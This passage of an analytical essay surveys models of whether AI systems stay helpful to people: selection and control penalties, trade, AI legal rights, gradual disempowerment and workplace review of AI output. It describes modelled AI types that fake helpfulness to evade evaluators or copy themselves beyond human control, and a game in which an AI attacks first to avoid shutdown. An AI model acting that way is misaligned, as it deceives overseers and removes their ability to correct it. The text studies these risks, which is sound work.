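Lo and Zhao prove that if the AI population can also outgrow the human one without human help, the outcome depends on whether the helpful share exceeds the required share. If it does, both populations grow without limit. If it falls short, AI instances become ever more numerous relative to people, and the human population declines towards zero. This includes a range of cases in which selection keeps AI systems partly helpful, but not enough to stop people dying out.

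### Why full dependence protects people

The outcome is different if AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer AI instances after each shock, so the AI population shrinks too. Its effect on people then weakens, so the human population can recover and never converges to zero, even if too few AI instances are helpful.

This cycle appears in one simulation where the favoured share was 20% and the required share was 32%. The human population declined as AI spread, and shocks then cut the AI population more and more deeply until it collapsed. The human population recovered, and the AI population began to grow again. If people stopped restoring AI completely, the first shock would end the AI population. With shocks in 2% of AI generations and 50 AI generations per human generation, the chance of at least one shock within a human generation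 is about 64%.

This means dependence can protect people from elimination even when it does not make machines kind, a benefit that Butler did not consider. But the protection is weaker than it sounds, because the simulation lets populations recover however small they become, whereas a real human population that fell to a few hundred might never recover. Recovery would also do little for people living near the low point of a cycle.

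Once lineages can restore themselves to some extent, luck matters more. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population can restore more AI instances. Human growth then raises the favoured helpful share, which supports further growth, while human decline lowers that share and leads to further decline. The lineages began with considerable ability to restore themselves, and people's capacity to restore them had to grow to almost six times the lineages' own before the favoured helpful share passed the required 32%.

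The outcome depended on whether the helpful share of AI rose high enough before the AI population grew too large. In one run, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the growth of AI, and the helpful share passed 32% in the fourth generation. From then on, the human population grew without limit. Another run with the same starting conditions had only one shock in the first generation. AI grew faster, human growth turned negative before the helpful share was high enough, and the human population declined towards zero. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. That figure applies to one set of invented numbers, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. The runs do show that the same incentives can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on chance events early on.

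### Penalties that are too strong

People now have a more direct power than restoration, which is to stop AI systems from being copied. In Lo and Zhao's model of control, people reduce the number of successors of any instance they judge to be self-directed. If they always judge correctly, selection favours helping whenever the penalty reduces an instance's successors by more than helping does.

The model also includes two other types of AI system. A "display" type looks helpful without being so, and an "escape" type copies itself outside the channels that people control. Both give up some growth but avoid penalties entirely, while evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of systems. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of an unpenalised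 self-directed instance.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems win only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring people. Above it, the risk of wrongful punishment means they do better by faking helpfulness than by helping. If evaluators misjudge more than about 27% of systems, no penalty favours genuine helpfulness. If they misjudge only 5%, helpful systems win even at the maximum penalty. In this example, regulators would do better to improve their tests before raising penalties.

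Mohseni's condition for sanctions has no upper limit of this kind, because his monitors never punish an innocent system and cheats cannot disguise themselves. Lo and Zhao's version is more realistic on both points. But it treats the effort needed to fake as fixed, and better tests would presumably make faking harder as well as reducing mistakes.

People also have to remain able to carry out the threat. Lo and Zhao suppose that staying independent of AI puts people at a disadvantage in normal times and benefits them only when AI systems fail. If such failures come in 6% of human generations and independence reduces reproduction by 30%, selection favours a population in which 20% of people are independent. If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50%, this one could impose only 10%, which is too little for selection to favour helping if helping puts AI systems at a 20% disadvantage.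 Reliable AI would therefore weaken people's control by making independence seem wasteful.

### After control ends

Control may produce helpful AI systems that do not stay helpful. Once people stop restricting which systems spread, selection depends on the rewards and restoration that remain. If there is no targeting and helping lowers a lineage's growth factor by 5%, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). If the display type won while control was in place, the systems were already self-directed before control ended.

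Partial targeting makes the decline much slower. In three simulated cases with 50 AI generations per human generation, average helpfulness stayed at or above 87% for the first human generation after control ended. It eventually settled near 48%, 38% and 20%, and in the last case people needed 33%. It typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to get close to those levels. Good behaviour in the decades after control ends would therefore be poor evidence that it will last.

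Learning might slow the decline further. Brennan and colleagues study agents that learn from what their environment rewards and pass on what they learn to their copies. If such an agent keeps all its experience, doubling its training under human judgement doubles the training on tasks alone needed to reverse it. Agents with limited memory are easier to change, and even well-trained agents can break rules long before their overall habits change. The effects of training still depend on what later environments reward.

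### How far to trust the model

Lo and Zhao's paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to check and extend the model, derive several of its results and prepare drafts, and they take responsibility for the final text. The paper includes full proofs, so other researchers can check the mathematics, but the results depend on assumptions, several of which are doubtful.

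The model includes only two behaviours, helpful and self-directed, and assumes that self-directed activity harms people. Much activity fits neither description. A chatbot may teach children well and also sell their data, and a program that only copies itself may be a nuisance rather than a threat. The predicted extinctions depend on the assumption of harm. If self-directed activity had no effect on people, the human population would keep growing however few AI systems were helpful.

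In the equation for human growth, the modeller sets the benefit and harm that AI activity brings to people. The equation does not explain how those effects arise, for example through food prices, wages or wars. It also measures only how many people there are, not how well they live. Birth rates have fallen in many countries as they grew richer, so an AI system that made everyone prosperous could count as harmful. A system that kept people in misery would count as helpful if it made the population grow.

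It is also unclear who does the restoring. In practice, the company that owns a failed system usually repairs it and mainly cares whether the system makes money, so this favours systems that served paying customers. Targeting may be fairly accurate if those customers are typical of the people the system affects, but accuracy could be close to chance if other people bear the harm.

Lo and Zhao did not calibrate the model to data, and they say that its thresholds are not forecasts. The probability of a shock is especially uncertain, because nobody has a record of failures that destroyed every AI instance except those that people restored. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no self-restoration, the favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them. Changing any one of four ranges, such as making shocks more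 frequent or helping cheaper, raised the figure to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and changing all four raised it to 99.7%, so the percentages mostly reflect the choice of ranges. Adding a reward of 20% of normal earnings, with the original ranges unchanged, raised the figure to 36.4%, more than any single change of range did.

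## Trade, law and institutions as reasons to cooperate with people

Lo and Zhao found that even small payments in normal times can greatly strengthen selection for helpful AI. Trade is the usual way to make such payments, and it doesn't require either side to care about the other, because each gives up something it values less than what it receives.

People can offer AI systems more than labour. They own almost all the land, power stations and computers that AI systems need. Courts and banks recognise their signatures, and customers often trust them more than they trust a machine. An AI agent that needs a warehouse for its delivery business, for example, can rent one from the owner. It would have to get past the police and the courts to take one by force or fraud, and it would need land, which somebody also owns, to build one. As long as renting is cheapest, agents that rent will earn more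 than agents that steal, and their operators will run more copies of them.

An AI system that needs a warehouse has a reason to cooperate with whoever controls it, whether that is a family, a dictator's holding company or another AI system. That reason disappears if the AI system buys the warehouse, because the seller then has nothing more that the system needs. Trade would tie AI systems to people in the long run only if people still had something to sell, and most people sell their work.

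### Comparative advantage and its limit

The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage suggests that an AI system could have reason to buy people's work even if it did everything better than they did. What matters is how much each side gives up to do a job. If an AI system and a person can each spend a day on reports or on repairs, for example, the relevant comparison is how many repairs each gives up to write a report.

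| | Reports in a day | Repairs in a day | Reports given up per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but it gives up two reports for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a report. If they trade one report for one repair, both gain. The person spends the day doing two repairs and receives two reports, instead of writing one report. The AI system gets two repairs for two reports, instead of giving up four reports to do the repairs itself.

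How much the person can earn depends on how scarce the AI system's time is. If reports sell for $50 each, a day of AI time is worth $5,000, and the two repairs a person can do in a day would take up $200 of it. A buyer would therefore pay the person up to $200 a day. But if anyone can always buy another AI-day for $50, fifty repairs cost $50 and two cost $2, so nobody will pay the person more than $2 a day. The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs, and both sides still do at least as well by trading as by not trading, but neither fact guarantees a wage that anyone can live on.

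The $2 earned from a day of repairs would buy a lot of anything AI systems produce, such as four reports at 50 cents each. It might not cover a day's food and housing, which need land and energy that AI companies may also want.

### Wages when computers can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a general model around the same limit. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the technology to do all valuable work with enough compute, meaning computing resources, and he assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. For each kind of work,

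amount done = human labour + compute / α,

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work, including therapy and other jobs that seem to need a human touch. For those jobs α may simply be very high.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live performance is probably supplementary. He proves that the economy eventually uses compute for every kind of bottleneck work. People can't just specialise in repairs and leave reports to AI, as Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might suggest, because the number of people is fixed while compute grows. If the economy needs one repair for every report, and 1,000 people do 2,000 repairs a day, any reports AI produces beyond 2,000 a day are useless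 without more repairs. The economy therefore puts compute into repairs as well, and the cost of that compute caps what a human repairer can charge.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of human labour),

where A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose that A is 1 and that replacing all human labour would take 10 units of compute. With 90 units of compute in the economy, output is 100 and wages are 10% of it. With 990 units, output is 1,000 and wages are 1% of it. Workers earn 10 in both cases, but the economy has grown tenfold without them. Supplementary work does not offer a way out. It stays in human hands only while people do it for less than the compute would cost.

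Restrepo also argues that total wages will be at least as high as before AGI. He imagines that a small, representative group of workers sets up a zone without AI and produces what it produced before AGI. A competitive economy already uses people as productively as it can, so moving them to the zone cannot raise total output. They must therefore already earn at least as much as they would there.

This argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because people in the zone would have to bid against AI companies for it. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise. But a worker who pays rent and receives none could be worse off. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose a lot while others gain. Where compute is plentiful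 and algorithms are the limiting factor, wages for a skill drop suddenly once AI can do the last task that required it.

The paper's title refers to a loss that wages do not measure. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in Restrepo's AGI economy nobody would miss them. People could therefore keep earning wages after the economy no longer depended on their work. Under Mohseni's condition for mutualism, they would have very little bargaining power.

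Restrepo's model also assumes that property rights hold. Anyone who wants human work pays the market price, and the model leaves out the possibility of robbing workers or driving them off their land.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes a common sceptical argument that AI would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants, because the strong have no need to buy from the weak. She replies that ants could do a great deal of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes and mending cracks that people cannot reach. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People charge about $35 an hour for light cleaning. People can kill ants but could not force them to do this work.

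Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People cannot tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a crude bargain would benefit both sides, such as people putting a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. AI systems can talk to people, so they would not face this obstacle. Trade therefore depends on whether both sides can state terms and keep to them, as well as on how productive they are.

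Her argument is a good reason to drop the comparison with ants, but it does not show that trade with AI would go well for people. She accepts that people will at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. The bargain over the house is also somewhat worrying, because the ants accept it partly to avoid extermination. A powerful AI system could offer people similar terms, and they might lose their homes even if they were right to accept.

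In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of the hope that an AGI would find it useful to trade even with much weaker creatures. On that reading, the model supports the hope but also shows how low the price of human labour could be.

### A conflict game

Trade is attractive only if fighting is worse. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein ask whether law could make fighting worse than trade. They consider AI systems that have goals people do not share, can plan strategically, and might win a conflict with people but could not be sure of it.

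Under current law such a system is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it with the state's backing. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, which gives people who realise this a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with the payoffs below, listing the AI system's result first and people's second. An "attack" by people includes shutting the system down.

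| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and any payoffs in the same order would create it.

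Threatening the AI system with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A bare right not to be deleted helps only in some cases. Suppose people put the system to work for their own ends, but the right forces them to treat it better, which moves 1,500 from them to the system. The system then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to hand over at least 1,000 to prevent a rebellion and would keep at most 2,999. They would then do better to leave the system alone, and it would do better to attack them. People would also be tempted to withdraw such a right later, because it reduces their payoff.

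Contracts give people and AI systems a reason to cooperate because both sides gain from them. The two sides cannot rely on a contract not to attack each other, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But they can make small contracts, such as exchanging computing time for a vaccine. Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side and an attack ends all trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. To make such contracts meaningful, Salib and Goldstein would also let AI systems own property, so that they can keep what they earn, and sue people who damage them. Companies already have these rights.

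Salib and Goldstein support the argument with evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but all the trading partners were human, and neither side could expect to make the other's work unnecessary.

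That expectation could defeat the argument. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means giving less value to gains that are distant or uncertain, and think that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But suppose that every trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, perhaps because the AI system learns to manage without people. The system can then expect 1,000 trades worth 3,000 in total, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Peace is better only if the chance is below 0.06% per trade. If each trade were worth 30, the limit would be 0.6%.

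Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side has to trust the other, because a party that expects to be attacked still does better to attack. If future trade is worth 10,000 to each side, each does better to hold back as long as the chance that the other will attack is below about 83%. If trade is worth 5,100, that chance has to be below about 9%. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI systems rights would help by showing them that people intend to trade. It probably would, though the signal would be weaker if a later parliament could easily repeal the rights.

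### Unequal power and rules that change

A peaceful bargain can still be bad for the weaker side. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from war and prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI side instead had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%. Both would still gain from peace, but people's share could be anything from 8% to 28%. If the AI side were certain to win and war would destroy only 2% of resources, people could get at most 2%.

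Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI system that could easily defeat people and had no use for them. They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful well past the point at which AI does every job better, but this depends on which resources AI systems are short of. A system short of chips could gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. A system short of energy, they write, would have an incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a powerful system might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors.

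Rights could also speed up the change in power, since an AI system that can own property can buy computers, weapons and influence. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have to disclose what they use compute for, and they could not invest in weapons or politics, or improve themselves without human oversight. They would also have no right to copy themselves, which may matter most for selection. An AI system that earned its own money and could freely pay for more copies would no longer need a developer to choose it, and the ecosystem scenario would replace the breeder scenario.

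All these duties depend on people enforcing them and lawmakers keeping them. AI systems may not need the vote to weaken them. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants keep their contract rights, although they often cannot vote, because governments would lose by destroying profitable trade. But a foreign company can also hire lobbyists and threaten to take its business elsewhere. Rich AI systems could do the same through human agents, and each exemption they won could make the next one easier to win. If AI systems came to dominate lawmaking, they might repeal these duties while keeping contract law.

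Trade also does not protect a group when the people with power profit from robbing it. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants to extort their money. This damaged Portugal's commerce, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds. Their game has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", so it cannot represent a faction that gains from an attack that hurts its own side.

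### Losing influence without a conflict

Salib and Goldstein want to prevent an attack, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without one. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent. As AI systems take over the work inside those institutions, that need shrinks. Ordinary commercial and political incentives could cause this loss of control, without a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough.

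Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend their wages. If AI does the work, wages fund a smaller share of spending, and companies turn to customers who still have money, such as the owners of computing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this process continuing until people without jobs cannot afford basic needs. Restrepo's model suggests that people could avoid this poverty and earn as much as ever, even as their share of income, and with it their influence on what the economy produces, fell towards zero.

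Culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it has tended to die out. AI systems can now write articles, recommend them and summarise them for other AI systems, so an idea could spread widely even if it didn't benefit people. For example, companion chatbots that make their users fond of AI might also make them less willing to restrict it, and companies would copy the chatbots because users kept talking to them.

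States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general strike can bring down a government, and so can soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue can often listen less to their citizens, and revenue from AI companies could have the same effect. A government with automated offices and police could still hold elections, but it would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

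Changes in one area can speed up changes in the others. AI companies can pay for political campaigns, and a government that depends on their taxes will hesitate to regulate them. Citizens who get their news from AI systems may see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that preventing this would require comprehensive regulation, international coordination and much more research.

### Replies to gradual disempowerment

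One reply is that people can have power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote, and shareholders can dismiss a company's directors without ever having worked there. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These examples are a strong objection to the idea that losing jobs automatically means losing influence. But pensioners and Norwegians live in countries that still need their children as workers and soldiers, and no country has yet tested whether voting rights survive when the state needs hardly anyone.

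AI could also help people defend their interests. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, citizens could spot harmful laws sooner and organise against them more easily. Loyal advisers would help less when each person gains from a choice that harms the group. A factory owner's adviser may tell the owner, correctly, that mass automation will weaken democracy and that the owner should still automate before a competitor does. To help in such cases, advisers would also have to help people make and enforce agreements.

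*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could bring a recession that cuts investment in AI, and angry voters could elect governments that restrict it. Data centres also need stable countries with working power grids. The process might therefore stop itself, but it would have to do so while votes and strikes still worked, and a slow decline might never provoke a big enough reaction at any one time.

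Restrepo's proposals for sharing the income from AI bear on the first reply. He suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing its returns. In the economy above, with 990 units of compute and total wages of 10, a one-tenth public stake in the compute would bring in 99, almost ten times the total wages. People's prosperity in such an economy would depend much more on what they owned than on whether anyone hired them. A public stake would also give them a claim on AI that did not depend on their being useful, if they kept enough political power to enforce it.

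### Institutions without people

AI systems can be integrated with institutions without being integrated with people. Institutions consist largely of roles and rules, and AI systems can fill the roles on every side of a transaction. An AI-run company could order parts from another AI-run company, insure the shipment with an automated insurer and pay its taxes to an automated ministry. They might all honour their contracts, and they would all depend on courts to enforce the rules. Selection in such an economy could strongly favour systems that are honest and reliable towards their trading partners, but few of those partners would be human.

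People can use laws to try to stay involved, for instance by requiring a human signature on every bank loan. Competition would weaken this rule, because a bank whose staff signed without reading would be faster than one whose staff checked. Ownership and voting rights would hold up better, since shareholders do not slow a company's daily work. But these rights exist only while courts, police and governments uphold them, and officials who no longer depended on people would have less reason to do so.

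## Whether workplaces choose AI that works with people

Employers already decide how closely people work with AI. One of the more detailed records of those decisions is the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's regular analysis of how people use its Claude models.

### Delegation and collaboration

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automation if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. This includes direct orders, such as a request to translate a document, and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something, or learns from it.

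Consumers mostly use the Claude.ai website and apps. Businesses often use the application programming interface (API), which lets their software send work to Claude. The consumer shares below come from *Economic primitives*, in which Anthropic (2026) compared successive editions, and the 77% comes from the September 2025 edition. Some conversations fit neither category.

| Data from | Consumer augmentation | Consumer automation | Business use |
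|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Mostly automation |

Consumers moved towards automation in 2025. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by February 2026 they had moved slightly back towards augmentation, and that automation had fallen sharply in business use. The fall is hard to interpret because much coding work had moved to the API by then. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits each job into many small requests, so part of the change may come from how the work is counted.

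These figures are only a rough guide to workplaces. Personal use and coursework made up 54% of Claude.ai conversations in February. A one-line instruction counts as automation even if the user then spends hours checking the result. The data also cover only one company's customers, who do an unusual amount of coding.

The June edition suggests that the product matters as much as the model. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. On a scale from 1 to 5, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code overall, and 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same model, Sonnet.

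People also stayed involved in better-paid work. Claude wrote 34% more per turn in conversations about tasks from high-wage occupations than in those about tasks from low-wage ones, but users also took 53% more turns. If AI were simply replacing people in valuable work, one would expect users to take fewer turns as Claude did more. But these conversations may be longer just because the work is harder, and a later model might need less guidance.

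### Whether teams beat AI working alone

Employers have a performance reason to keep people involved only if a person and an AI system together do better than the AI system alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the teams performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or AI system alone, whichever was better. That is about 2 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

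The result depended on the task. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse on decisions, such as classifying images, and 0.19 better on creating things, such as text, though the gain was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Working together also helped when people were better than the AI system to begin with, and hurt when the system was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%.

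A reviewer can go from useful to harmful as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI system's mistakes but also overrules a tenth of its correct answers. If the system alone is right 70% of the time, the team is right 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). If the system alone is right 90% of the time, the team is right only 86% of the time. This reviewer helps when the system's accuracy is below about 83% and does harm when it is above that. To stay useful, reviewers have to get better at telling which answers are wrong.

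The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2023, so most of them used much weaker systems than today's. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with an even worse result for teams. The researchers gave about 1,300 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in under 35%, no better than people using their usual sources. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to doctors.

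Usage data from November 2025 suggest, by contrast, that AI does better on long tasks when people work with it. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude's success rate through the API fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that the rate in chat would not fall to 50% until tasks took about 19 hours. Its researchers attribute the gap to chat users, who can correct Claude along the way. However, this was not an experiment, so people may have brought easier tasks to chat. Claude itself also judged whether each task had succeeded.

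*Learning curves* offers some further support for collaboration. People who had used Claude for at least six months gave it fewer direct orders than newer users did and went back and forth with it more. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after allowing for the task, model and country. But people who found Claude unhelpful may have left before reaching six months, which would make the remaining users look more skilled.

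The performance argument for integration is weak for decisions that have a clear right answer and that AI systems already get right more often than people. It is stronger for long or open-ended work, where a person can redirect the work partway through. Employers also care about more than average accuracy. A hospital might accept slightly more small errors if involving doctors prevented a rare fatal one.

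### Human review as a bottleneck

Software development has the best evidence on what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before the code goes into the product. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data that the analytics company Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and review time rose by 91%.

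*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes were larger, and those that people reviewed took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. Human reviewers did not get any faster, so the company kept up by letting more work skip human review.

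People reviewed more pull requests even though the share they reviewed fell. The study estimates that the number of pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.8. A team that submitted 100 a month before the order would then submit 180. People would review about 122 of them, up from 89, and the number that no person looked at would rise from 11 to about 58.

Developers reversed 1.4 times as many changes as before, but the total number of changes rose by more, so the share reversed fell. This is somewhat reassuring about quality, but a team can reverse only the faults it notices, and fewer people were checking for them.

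More code does not necessarily mean more finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in releases. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Human review could explain part of the gap between code and releases, but it cannot explain why downloads did not keep pace with releases. Few people may have wanted some of the extra software.

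The same problem appears outside software. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the interviewees' most common complaint was the volume of AI output that people had to check, which came up 49 times, while regulation came up four times. However, checking cancelled out the time saved in only 5% of about 300 uses. At one firm, staff still spent more than ten minutes on each claim after automation, when two would have been enough.

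### Anthropic as an early case

Anthropic has also studied its own staff. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that in August 2026, the AI agents staff directed worked six hours for every hour of human work. Employees outside technical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person.

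That last figure implies that developers face strong pressure to reduce the time agents spend waiting for people. If an agent waits for 80 minutes of a 100-minute session, doubling its working speed saves 10 minutes, while halving the wait saves 40. Developers can do this by making the agent's questions quicker to answer, which keeps people involved, or by having it ask fewer questions, which may not keep them involved.

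The pressure may be weaker than the figure suggests. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer. If agents wait because someone is deciding what is worth building, removing the wait could just produce more software that nobody needs.

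Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A year earlier, Anthropic's engineers said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The two figures measure different things, so they don't establish how fast delegation grew. The newer figure suggests that people can remain formally in charge while an AI system directs much of the work.

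### Easier review or no review

A shortage of reviewers' time could favour AI systems whose work is easy to check. Suppose a firm requires a person to approve every change and has 40 hours of reviewers' time a week. If one coding agent's changes take 30 minutes each to review and another's take 10, the firm can release 80 changes a week from the first agent or 240 from the second. It therefore has good reason to buy the second, even if that agent is slower or costs more.

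This advantage disappears if the firm drops the requirement. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between developers who see human review as the obstacle to AI's productivity gains and those who think people must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has told its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

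Whether a firm has people check an AI system's work should depend partly on what mistakes cost the firm. If each review costs $50 and reviewing prevents one fault in every 100 changes, the firm spends $5,000 for each fault it prevents. That is worth paying for a payments system, where a fault might cost millions, but probably not for an internal dashboard. As AI systems make fewer mistakes, the cost per prevented fault rises, and more firms will find it cheaper to stop checking.

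Firms will also check AI systems' work too little when mistakes harm other people rather than the firms themselves, unless the law makes the firms pay for the harm. Such liability would increase demand for AI systems whose work people can easily check, because more firms would have to check it.

The evidence so far leans towards removing or automating review. In the study by He and colleagues, AI-written changes altered a median of 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes, and the company relied more on automated reviewers. But the company was under orders to double its output, which is not typical. Developers in *Level Up!* also used AI to understand changes and decide where to focus, which makes human reviewers more effective without replacing them.

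### Keeping staff and hiring fewer

Employers can choose AI that works well with their current staff and still need fewer people later. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account of the interviews at 58 companies, reports that only two had eliminated a job entirely because of automation. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. But two thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI, and nine had cut contractors. One financial company had let go well over a hundred contractors abroad.

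A firm can shrink its workforce considerably without layoffs by hiring fewer people. If a tenth of its employees leave each year and it replaces half of them, a staff of 100 falls to about 60 in ten years. Meanwhile, the remaining employees might find AI helpful and feel secure in their jobs.

Young workers lose most from automation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first estimate, reported by Fortune (2025), was a 13% relative decline. In that earlier version, the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI for automation and did not appear where they mainly used it for augmentation. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of use affect workers differently.

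Other factors could explain the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before the decline began, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The earlier version of the study partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firms and checking that the result held without technology companies. A general downturn at a firm would not explain why its most exposed young workers did worse than its other young workers. But firms might also have moved junior jobs abroad, or cut them because of what they expected AI to do soon.

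A more cautious Anthropic working paper from March 2026 found no systematic increase in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and only tentative evidence of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to TechInformed. The two studies are compatible because graduates who aren't hired into these occupations may take other jobs or stay in education, and so not count as unemployed.

Anthropic's hiring shows the same pattern. Between early 2025 and 2026, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the total number of technical hires still grew, but about a third of the machine learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. If many firms hire this way, they may eventually run short of people experienced enough to judge an AI system's work, since people usually learn to do that in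 junior jobs.

### What adoption reveals about AI systems

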